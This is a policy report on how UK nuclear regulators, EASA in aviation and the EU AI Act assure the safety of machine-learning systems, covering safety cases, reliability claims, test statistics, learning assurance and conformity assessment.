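An operator has to keep its safety case up to date for as long as the plant exists. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews, and condition 22 requires the operator to control any modification that may affect safety. The operator grades each modification by the harm it could do if designed or carried out badly. ONR can require operators to get its consent before they begin a modification, move it to its next stage, or restart a reactor after a periodic shutdown. It can also direct an operator to shut plant down.

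If an operator wants a machine-learning program to adjust the flow of cooling water, ONR can withhold consent because the operator's evidence is unconvincing. It does not have to show that the program is dangerous or wait for it to cause harm.

British nuclear law is mostly "goal-setting", meaning that it sets out what operators must achieve and lets them choose the method. The central goal is to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so some precautions are required even when they cost more than the benefit. In the earlier drone example, lowering the alert threshold was worthwhile only if each missed defect cost more than £39,800. If a cost became grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, the company would have to lower the threshold even if a missed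 defect cost only £13,300. The law sets no such ratio, and inspectors expect a higher one where an accident would do more harm. Some risks are intolerable however much it would cost to reduce them.

Inspectors compare an operator's choices with "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods that would normally satisfy the duty. They also use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and a set of technical guides. None of these is law, and an operator may depart from them if it can justify the alternative. The drawback of this flexibility is that the industry sometimes finds it hard to work out and show what ALARP and BAT require, which can add expense and delay, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. BAT, or "best available techniques", is a similar test for environmental protection.

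### Two strands of evidence for safety software

A reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. If a computer makes that decision, ONR expects two kinds of evidence: production excellence and independent confidence-building. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, explains both.

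Production excellence concerns how the supplier made the system. Engineers should write a complete specification, follow recognised standards, check each phase against the one before, and test every function. People who took no part in the specification or design should validate the system before installation. If an assessor finds a weakness in the process, such as a missing review, the operator must compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness.

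In independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. One method is static analysis, which searches the code for faults without running it. The team also assesses whether the supplier's tests were adequate. If the team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, find out how they got through the production process, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

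Operators need both strands because a test can reveal only the faults it triggers. ONR and regulators abroad have taken the common position that assessors cannot judge safety software by testing the end product alone, since the quality of specification, design and coding also matters.

### How reliable can an operator claim its software is?

ONR limits the reliability that operators can claim for a system, however good their evidence. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system will not work when the plant needs it. If an operator has no robust justification, ONR accepts no claim of a probability lower than about 3 in 10. Operators can justify a lower figure by applying the two strands, but with current techniques the limit for any single computer-based safety system is 1 in 10,000. Less important systems have looser limits.

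| Safety class | Usual claim | Best claim | Failure-free tests for the best claim, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 46,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 460 |

The numbers of tests follow from the failure-bound formula in the power network example, with a 1% chance of a lucky pass instead of 5%:

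*n* = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 4.6/*p*

For a failure probability *p* of 1 in 10,000, this gives about 46,000 tests, the figure in ONR's guide. At 95% confidence the operator would need only 30,000. ONR also allows 50% confidence for best estimates in models of a whole plant's risk, which would require about 7,000 tests. A claim of "1 in 10,000" is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator also states the confidence level.

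A protection system is easier to test than the drone company's model because engineers can simulate the demands. Running 46,000 tests at one a minute would take 32 days. Each test has to start with the system in the same state, and the mix of tests has to match the demands the system will meet in use. Engineers also need a reliable way to tell whether each response was correct. If the system fails a test, they must correct the fault and test the new version.

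A run without failures is not enough, because ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on engineering analysis, with statistics in support. If a plant needs more protection than one computer can provide, the operator must add a different kind of protection. When an operator combines different safety systems for the most important functions and one uses a computer, ONR expects at least one of the others to work without a computer, so that a single software fault cannot disable them all.

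### Where machine learning strains each strand

The safety consultancy Adelard examined this problem for ONR in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). The difficulties with production excellence begin with the specification. An engineer can specify that a reactor must shut down above a certain temperature, and a reviewer can find the line of code that does it. Nobody can write an equally complete rule for recognising a crack in a photograph, and if they could, machine learning would probably be unnecessary. The training data takes the place of the specification, and developers cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of the model.

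Repairs are also harder. Retraining a model to correct one error may alter its answers to any other input, so developers have to repeat all the tests, whereas a programmer who fixes a line of ordinary code can usually work out what else the change will affect. The supplier has little settled good practice to follow, because methods vary between projects and soon go out of date.

Independent confidence-building is harder for an AI model because the outside team has less to examine. Static analysis can show that the software running the model will not crash, but not whether the model's weights will let it recognise a crack. The team must rely mostly on tests, and each test reveals less than it would for ordinary software. If a conventional program responds correctly at 340 and 345 degrees, an engineer can inspect the code and conclude that it will also do so at 342, whereas a neural network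 may give different answers to two nearly identical images.

Adelard concluded in March 2026 that an AI component could not yet match the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The failure-bound formula does not remove this obstacle because, for a neural network as for any other system, it applies only if the tests represent real use. Tests could plausibly do so for a fixed model that reads six sensors, but this is much harder for a model that interprets camera images through dust and changing light. If a model keeps learning in service, the version in use soon differs from the one that passed the tests.

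Engineers can still use an unreliable component if something else limits the damage. In the cooling-water example, a simple conventional device could reject any setting outside a safe range. The safety case would then depend mainly on that device, which engineers can assess under the two strands. The operator would still have to show that frequent bad settings from the AI did not put undue strain on the rest of the plant.

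### AI for inspection and paperwork, and AI for control

In September 2024 ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts, the CNSC and the NRC, jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) describes this as the first time international regulators had worked together to produce AI principles for the nuclear sector. The joint paper sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without people. The examples in the table's bottom row are the regulators' own.

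| | AI advises or assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Searching old maintenance records | Steering a cleaning robot in an office |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Helping to design or maintain safety systems | Controlling or protecting a reactor |

AI for inspection and paperwork usually belongs on the left, because someone can check its output before acting on it. AI for control and protection belongs at the bottom right, where there may be no time to check, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must be able to contain its failures.

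Using AI for paperwork can still affect safety. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends doing less work. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor and places extra demands on its safety systems. Suppose the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If demands rise from one a year to five, the expected interval between failures falls from 10,000 years to 2,000, even though the protection system itself is unchanged. An error in an AI-written section of a safety case could also go unnoticed for years if no qualified engineer checked it.

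The regulators' other example supports using AI. Workers handle some radioactive materials in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. A robot with AI might damage the cabinet, but this risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. Under the ALARP test, an operator can count this benefit.

The three regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology. They point out that nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that an AI component will fail, so operators may have to depend on the rest of the system for reliability. The joint paper has no legal force. Its disclaimer says it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and one country may refuse a use that another accepts.

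### The sandbox exercises

ONR and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox for AI in the nuclear sector in 2023. Participants considered a robotic glove box and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about the strength of structures (ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot*, 2023). The regulators found little established good practice to judge AI against (World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*).

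A second exercise ran from September 2025 to March 2026. It received £260,000 of government money, according to NIA's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a series of workshops in which regulators and operators wrote mock assurance cases. Participants did not test AI systems in the sandbox itself, so the exercise resembled Ofgem's AI Reg Lab more than Ofgem's technical sandbox.

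One case, involving Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station, concerned X-ray images of welds. One AI component would pick out the images that showed defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A qualified radiographer would review the actionable defects but only a sample of the rest. The target was the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at 95% confidence.

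The developers could meet this target under the failure-bound formula by finding 29 defects out of 29, because a model that detected only 90% of defects would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A top-class protection system needs 46,000 tests. The lower standard is reasonable only because weld inspection is one of several layers of protection, and a missed flaw does not by itself release radiation. The test images also all showed defects, so the test could not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm on a sound weld, although sound welds are far more common.

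The other case concerned radioactive waste at Sellafield and at sites run by Nuclear Restoration Services. In one application, AI would estimate the stiffness of sludge from video of falling drops and advise staff how far to fill a container, but staff would make the final decision. The preliminary target was for the AI to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three.

In the other, AI would pick out particular items so that intermediate-level waste could go to a different store from low-level waste. The model detected about 80% of them, whereas the existing manual process had put no items in the wrong category. A separate, non-AI gamma detector would check the items the AI picked out and catch any wrong choices, but the operator would also have to show in the safety case what happened to the items the AI missed. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated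 sorting could save more than £400 million, so operators have a strong incentive to solve this problem.

ONR found no fundamental reason these concepts would be incompatible with existing rules. That is encouraging but not approval, and a separate team of inspectors would assess any real application. Each model was fixed after training and performed one narrow task. None controlled or protected a reactor, so the exercise provides little evidence about the hardest uses.

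### Does the burden of proof keep out useful AI?

The most prominent critic of Britain's nuclear rules has been the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent panel that the prime minister commissioned. Its interim report (2025) described a culture of "risk aversion irrespective of cost" and excessive bureaucracy. Its final report, in November 2025, found that the system had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to ONR's account in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026).

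One objection to applying this rule to AI is that delay can also cause harm. While an operator gathers evidence about a robotic glove box, its workers continue to receive radiation that the robot might have spared them. Operators may also abandon good ideas without asking the regulator. In April 2024 ONR acknowledged that preconceptions about what a regulator will accept can lead to overly conservative thinking. It also reported that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI for critical safety or security functions. This could reflect excessive caution or a technology that was not ready.

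Defenders of the system reply that it demands less evidence where failure would do less harm. The difference between 29 tests and 46,000 supports their claim. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) applies the same principle to AI. It rates the risk as low if failures are easy to detect and have at most a minor effect on safety functions, and as high if they are hard to detect and could have a significant effect. Adelard recommends starting with uses such as predicting maintenance needs, then moving to AI that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits. Safety-critical uses would come last, and some might never be justifiable.

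This answers the objection in principle, but only partly in practice. An operator may know that a weld-inspection model needs less evidence than a protection system, but not what evidence about training data an inspector will accept. The first applicant has to pay to find out. The second sandbox took seven months and ten partners to examine two groups of uses, and ONR admits that it may be unable to run more when the industry needs them because it relies on competitive government funding. The burden is easier to defend for control and protection systems, because Adelard and the three regulators agree that current methods cannot establish the reliability of most AI components.

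The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, including a programme to increase the use of digital technology and AI. In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they were speeding up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). But by the end of that month only ten of the recommendations had progressed significantly, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

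ONR is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles. It consulted from July to September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026)). Its guide to computer-based safety systems is due for review in the same month. Adelard has recommended that ONR add material to the principles on judging training data, and consider replacing the two strands with more detailed claims and evidence for AI. Faster licensing would help an operator that already has a convincing safety case, but operators using machine learning first need to know what such a case would contain.

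## Aviation, where the regulator publishes accepted ways to comply

A nuclear operator that wants to use machine learning has little way of knowing in advance what evidence an inspector will accept. European aviation law has a mechanism that could solve this problem. The law sets a duty, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a method it accepts for meeting that duty. A company may use a different method if it can show that the alternative also satisfies the law. As in nuclear power, companies must prove safety, because an airliner needs a certified design before it can carry passengers. The published method is optional, so it falls into the third legal position, a recognised route to compliance. EASA is writing such methods for AI but had not adopted any by September 2026.

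### How an accepted method works

According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, AMC are non-binding standards that cannot create additional obligations. But they carry a presumption of compliance, so the authorities must recognise a company that follows one as complying with the law. One AMC on aircraft software, for example, accepts the industry standard ED-12C, known in the United States as DO-178C. EASA can still find that a company applied ED-12C badly, but it cannot object to the company's choice of that standard.

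A company that prefers another method can propose an alternative means of compliance. *Alternative Means of Compliance*, from Poland's aviation authority (ULC), sets out the procedure. The authority studies the company's documents and inspects the company if necessary. If the method satisfies the law, the authority allows the company to use it and sends the details to EASA and the other member states. Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act similarly give companies an accepted way to comply.

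This gives companies more certainty than Ofgem's guidance, but an AMC also commits the authorities, so EASA has to be confident a method is good enough before publishing it. For AI, it has approached this by issuing drafts over several years and excluding the most dangerous uses.

### The roadmap and the three levels

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first concept paper, on AI that assists people, in December 2021. The second roadmap, in May 2023, proposed general rules for AI across aviation, followed by rules for particular fields (AIN's *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2023)). The second concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, followed in March 2024 and extended the first to AI that works in a team with people. EASA can refer to this paper in an individual certification project but does not treat it as definitive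 guidance, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it leaves to people. The examples in the table are illustrations for a landing system.

| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI provides information; the human decides and acts | Outlining the runway on a display |
| 1B | AI helps the human choose; the human decides and acts | Advising the pilot to abandon a landing |
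| 2A | AI cooperates and may act; the human oversees and can override it | Steering towards a runway the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | AI collaborates on a shared goal; the human oversees and can override it | Working out a new approach with the pilot and flying it |
| 3A | AI decides and acts; a human monitors remotely | Landing while someone watches from the ground |
| 3B | AI decides and acts without human involvement | Landing alone |

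A later addition, Level 0, covers AI that processes information without influencing decisions. EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050, according to Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

A system with little authority can still be dangerous. If a Level 1 display outlined a taxiway as the runway, a tired pilot might land on it. EASA therefore also considers the harm a failure could do. Aircraft components are graded from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept no machine learning in components graded A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, EASA will accept it only in components graded D. Designers can sometimes justify a lower grade for ordinary components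 that back each other up, but EASA does not yet allow this within the AI part of a system.

### The formal proposal and what followed

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposal for AI rules. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" and responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that learns from data, at Levels 1 and 2. Its specifications are general, and a second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each field of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned this second proposal for 2026.

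Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had not published its responses, and the second proposal was still to come (Ryan, 2026, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). On 3 June, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

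### Why tracing code is not enough

Under DO-178C, engineers working on important software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They also record which lines of code their tests run. If no test runs a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

Engineers can do all this for the program that runs a neural network, but they will learn little about the network. The program consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Processing any one photograph runs nearly every line, so a single test gives almost complete coverage. The program is also the same whether the weights, the numbers learned in training, are excellent or random.

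Aviation authorities require more careful software development where an error could do more harm, whereas ONR asks for a probability of failure. The aviation approach assumes that errors are mistakes that careful engineers can find and remove, but a trained model will give some wrong answers even if nobody made a mistake. EASA's solution, "learning assurance", still emphasizes careful development but adds data checks and measurements of the model's performance.

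### Learning assurance for a runway detector

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They work down from requirements for the whole aircraft to individual components, then back up through testing. EASA draws learning assurance as a W. The first V goes down through data and training, then up to tests of the trained model. The second goes down through installation, then up to tests of the model on the aircraft's own computer.

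Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses of AI in aviation. In this example, a fictional company fits a camera to the nose of a small passenger aircraft. A model outlines the runway on the pilot's display, and the pilot decides whether and how to land. This is a Level 1A system, and its grade is C. The company's figures are also fictional, but the steps are EASA's.

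**Requirements.** The company specifies that the detector must work in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres, on paved runways 0.5 to 5 kilometres away. It also sets limits for the camera, such as brightness and blur from vibration. Some limits depend on others, so the company might allow distances of up to 5 kilometres in clear air but only 3 in haze. The performance target is a correct runway outline in at least 98% of photographs taken in these conditions. Experts on the aircraft and the model review these requirements.

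**Data management.** EASA suggests dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each. Six bands of distance, five positions of the sun, four bands of visibility and three runway surfaces make 360 boxes. EASA also expects performance evaluation to cover every pair of operating parameters, which is a much weaker test than filling every box. There are 119 pairs of values, such as "low sun and concrete", and 30 well-chosen photographs could cover them all while leaving 330 boxes empty. The test could therefore miss a detector that fails only when a low sun, haze and pale concrete occur together.

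For this reason EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole set of conditions, but it leaves experts to judge how much is needed. Even 360 full boxes would not cover every possible background behind the runway, since nobody can list them all. The company can supplement its photographs with artificial ones, although EASA prefers real photographs for the final test.

**Training.** Before training starts, the company records the type of model, the learning method and the results it expects. It must also confirm that the model cannot keep learning in service. A model can be too simple to capture important patterns, or so complex that it memorises its examples. The company must show that training is repeatable, because if a different random starting point produces a very different detector, a good result may be due in large part to chance.

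To verify the trained model, the company uses test photographs that it kept out of training. If the model fails and the developers revise it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. They also test the model on snow, fog, scenes outside the permitted conditions and images altered to deceive it.

EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. One classical formula is

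gap < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the type of model, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If *d* and *N* are both one million and *δ* is 5%, the gap could be as large as 83 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion photographs. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

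The alternative is to calculate a bound from the test set, which works for a model of any complexity. If the detector makes six errors in 600 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 2%, which just meets the target. A minute of video from one landing would not count as 600 independent trials, so the company needs closer to 600 separate approaches. Even then it would have fewer than two per box on average, so the result would be weak evidence about any particular combination of conditions.

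**Installation.** The aircraft's computer may have less memory than the one used for training, or store numbers less precisely. If the company compresses the model in a way that changes its answers, it must return to the training stage and assess the effect. It then repeats the tests on the installed model, including tests with the real camera, and explains any differences. Speed also matters, because an aircraft approaching at 70 metres a second travels 35 metres during a half-second delay, and the outline would lag behind the view. EASA notes that existing guidance does not cover some features of graphics processors, the chips that commonly run neural networks. Finally, the company checks that its tests covered every requirement and that the conditions it defined at the start still make sense.

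**Monitoring in flight.** A runtime monitor removes the outline and alerts the pilot if visibility drops below 5 kilometres or the image looks unlike the training data. This would not catch every error. On a clear day, the system could outline a taxiway beside the runway and the monitor might not react, because all the conditions are permitted and the image may resemble the training data. The company could guard against this by comparing the outline with the aircraft's satellite position and a map of the airport. EASA also requires the system to record data, so that the company can detect drift and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

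### Criticisms and EASA's answers

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concern that compliance could slow development and require significant investment. EASA (2026) replies that the effort should match the risk and how far people rely on the system. For instance, if people fully and independently verify an AI tool's output, the tool may need no formal qualification. This should help companies that use AI to draft documents, although checking everything may take as much time as the tool saves.

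*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) makes a different criticism, that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for achieving them. EASA has so far given companies little certainty about these. Its concept paper lists "anticipated" means of compliance, and the agency looks to a research project, MLEAP, for better ways to judge data and robustness. Leaving the method open lets companies use new techniques, but it also weakens the main advantage of an AMC, which is that a company knows what will be enough to comply.

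The scheme also excludes systems that learn in service. EASA told Halldale that models must learn offline and that companies must introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. This keeps the model in use the same as the one that passed the tests, but a detector that misidentifies new runway markings will keep doing so until its next approved update.

The 2024 concept paper did not cover large language models, and EASA was still discussing research on them at its conference in September 2026. Developers are already building systems before the rules are in place. One featured at the same conference, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

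The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants that to be true of every system. It told Halldale that it opposed giving AI even limited operational authority, and warned that a model used outside its intended conditions might produce a made-up answer with no warning to the crew. Its position conflicts with Level 2, at which AI may decide and act under supervision. EASA relies on explanations, training and the pilot's power to override, but accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A company would need trials with real crews to show that the override works.

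The group that helped develop the NPA included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. EASA needs their technical knowledge, but the companies have an interest in an accepted method that suits their own products. A lenient method is hard to correct case by case, because anyone who follows it is presumed to comply. Public consultation partly guards against this.

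### Britain's Civil Aviation Authority

Britain left EASA at the end of 2020, and its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) still uses AMC but now adopts its own, under the aviation law that Britain kept. The CAA's 2024 AI strategy builds on the government's five general principles, while EASA's proposal responds to the detailed requirements of the AI Act, which does not apply in Britain. A company selling the runway detector in both markets needs to satisfy both authorities, and following an EASA method for AI would not automatically give it a presumption of compliance with the CAA.

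## The EU AI Act and self-assessed infrastructure systems

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of an AI system that protects a power grid will check the system against the legal requirements itself before selling it in the European Union. It will sign a declaration that the system complies and keep the evidence in case the authorities ask for it. The supplier will not need to convince an outside body, unlike an aircraft maker, which must convince EASA that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. The Act therefore puts assurance in the fourth legal position, because skipping the checks will be a breach but the law requires only first-party assurance. The duties for infrastructure begin on 2 December 2027.

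The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the supplier is. It bans a few uses of AI and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. A network company that builds and uses its own grid software is both a provider and a deployer.

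### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III to the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. One is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for an AI system to fall into this category. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, to prevent or limit physical harm to people or property. Its user must also be a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has identified as such under an EU directive on essential services. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

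| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Monitoring water pressure | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant but cannot intervene |
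| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning of possible power cuts; checking photographs of newly installed meters |

AI that serves only cyber security also falls outside the category, as do safety components in nuclear energy production, which have their own rules.

The examples do not settle every case. The European Commission treats detecting anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check. A control-room tool could easily do both. The drone system from earlier sections would also be a borderline case if its owner operated in the EU. It detects worn parts whose neglect could lead directly to harm, which the guidelines list as a safety function. But the Commission excludes maintenance tools for gas pipelines where existing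 safety systems keep working independently. The drone system would probably not be high-risk while helicopter patrols continued, but it would be harder to exclude if the company cancelled them.

In July 2026, two months after the Commission's draft appeared, the EU changed the definition of a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could matter for systems that forecast imbalances between electricity supply and demand, since a power cut could endanger hospital patients. In its draft, the Commission accepted that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it left these systems out because it saw no direct link to harm.

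The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

Classification also determines how much the authorities will know about a system. A provider may decide that its system belongs to a listed use but poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. If it decides that the system is not a safety component, the system is outside Annex III, and the provider has no duty under the Act to record that decision or tell anyone about it.

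### The duties applied to one grid-control system

Overhead power lines sag as they heat up, and a line that touches a tree can start a fire. Suppose a supplier sells software that estimates the temperature of 1,000 lines every minute from the current and the weather. If a line is about to overheat, the software signals nearby wind farms to cut their output. The network company is a critical entity, and its existing protection reacts to short circuits but not to slow overheating, so the software is high-risk. If conventional equipment could prevent the overheating independently, the Commission would take that into account, and the software might fall outside the category.

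The supplier starts with risk management, which has to continue throughout the system's life. Article 9, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. A missed warning could cause a fire, and false warnings on many lines at once could leave the grid short of power. A control room might also misuse the system by raising the temperature limit during a shortage. Where technically feasible, the supplier has to reduce such risks through design, for example by setting a maximum temperature that users cannot change. It then adds controls for the remaining risks and gives users the information they need.

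Before the sale, the supplier must test the software against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but the Act does not set the figures. If the supplier decides that the software may miss no more than one in 1,000 dangerous cases, the rule of three calls for about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, compared with about 300 for a limit of one in 100. The threshold must suit the system's purpose, but nobody outside the company has to approve it before the sale.

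The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also reflect the place where the system will be used. Wind cools power lines, so a model trained on data from lines on an open plain could underestimate temperatures in a sheltered valley. The supplier would have to identify and address this gap, perhaps by collecting data from valleys or excluding them from the permitted use.

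The supplier records these choices in a technical file, which it must complete before the sale and keep for ten years afterwards. The file describes the system's design, data and limitations, and includes signed and dated test reports. The software must also log events automatically, such as each instruction to a wind farm. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months. A careful network company would keep them longer, because investigators of a fire in July might not ask for them until the following spring.

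For human oversight, the supplier must design the software so that staff can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Staff also need a safe alternative, such as a fixed and cautious limit on the current in each line. They do not have to approve every action, and may have no time to consider each order during a heatwave, when many lines heat up together.

The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and the supplier must state the accuracy in its instructions. The software makes about 526 million estimates a year, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would result in about 526 unnecessary orders to the wind farms annually. A customer would learn more from that number than from the rate. To check robustness, the supplier could disconnect a weather station and see whether the software detected the loss.

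Finally, the supplier needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, changes and incidents. It is meant to ensure that the next version of the software gets the same scrutiny as the current one.

### Who decides whether the system complies

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold. For some of these systems, the assessment is done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Infrastructure providers instead assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (*Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

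Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure in three parts. The supplier verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical file to decide whether the software complies. It then checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after the sale are consistent with the file.

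Under Annex III, only providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body, and they can often avoid one by applying the relevant standards in full. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical file, and continues to supervise the quality management system. The grid supplier could not obtain this official assessment even if it wanted one, because the European Union's list of the work that notified bodies can apply to do includes biometric systems but not the infrastructure uses in Annex III. The supplier could hire an ordinary auditor, but the audit would have no special legal status.

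Once satisfied, the supplier signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software.

After the sale, the supplier has to collect and analyse data on how the software performs. The supplier would need the network company's help to learn about lines that overheated without a warning. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use them before the duties begin.

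Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If a false alarm blacked out a city for three hours, the provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible because the power returned. The provider would still have to report the incident if it seriously harmed someone's health or caused serious damage to property.

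### Less public information, and no rights assessment

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database, much of which the public can search. Under Article 49, providers of infrastructure systems register them at national level instead. Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how most Annex III systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them, but it exempts infrastructure systems.

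The Omnibus left both exceptions in place. It did not amend Article 49, and in Article 27 it changed only the paragraphs on reusing a data protection assessment and on a questionnaire to help deployers.

Secrecy about grid software is reasonable because a public list would help attackers choose targets. The exemption from the rights assessment is harder to defend. Suppose that whenever a line overheated, the software cut off the same three villages instead of wind farms. The supplier must consider fundamental rights in its risk management, but it may know nothing about these villages. The network company knows them, but the Act does not require it to carry out the assessment.

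### Harmonised standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data without defining either. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. Following a standard on data quality, for example, would not show that staff can stop the software. As with EASA's acceptable means of compliance, following a standard is optional.

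The standards are late, and the first draft to reach public consultation, prEN 18286 on quality management systems, did so in October 2025. A draft creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. In July 2026 the EU's legislators still cited the "delayed availability of standards" as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, and they identified no finished standard that an infrastructure provider could use in the meantime. The Commission can fill gaps with "common specifications", which create the same presumption as finished standards. Without either, a provider must show from scratch that its methods satisfy the Act.

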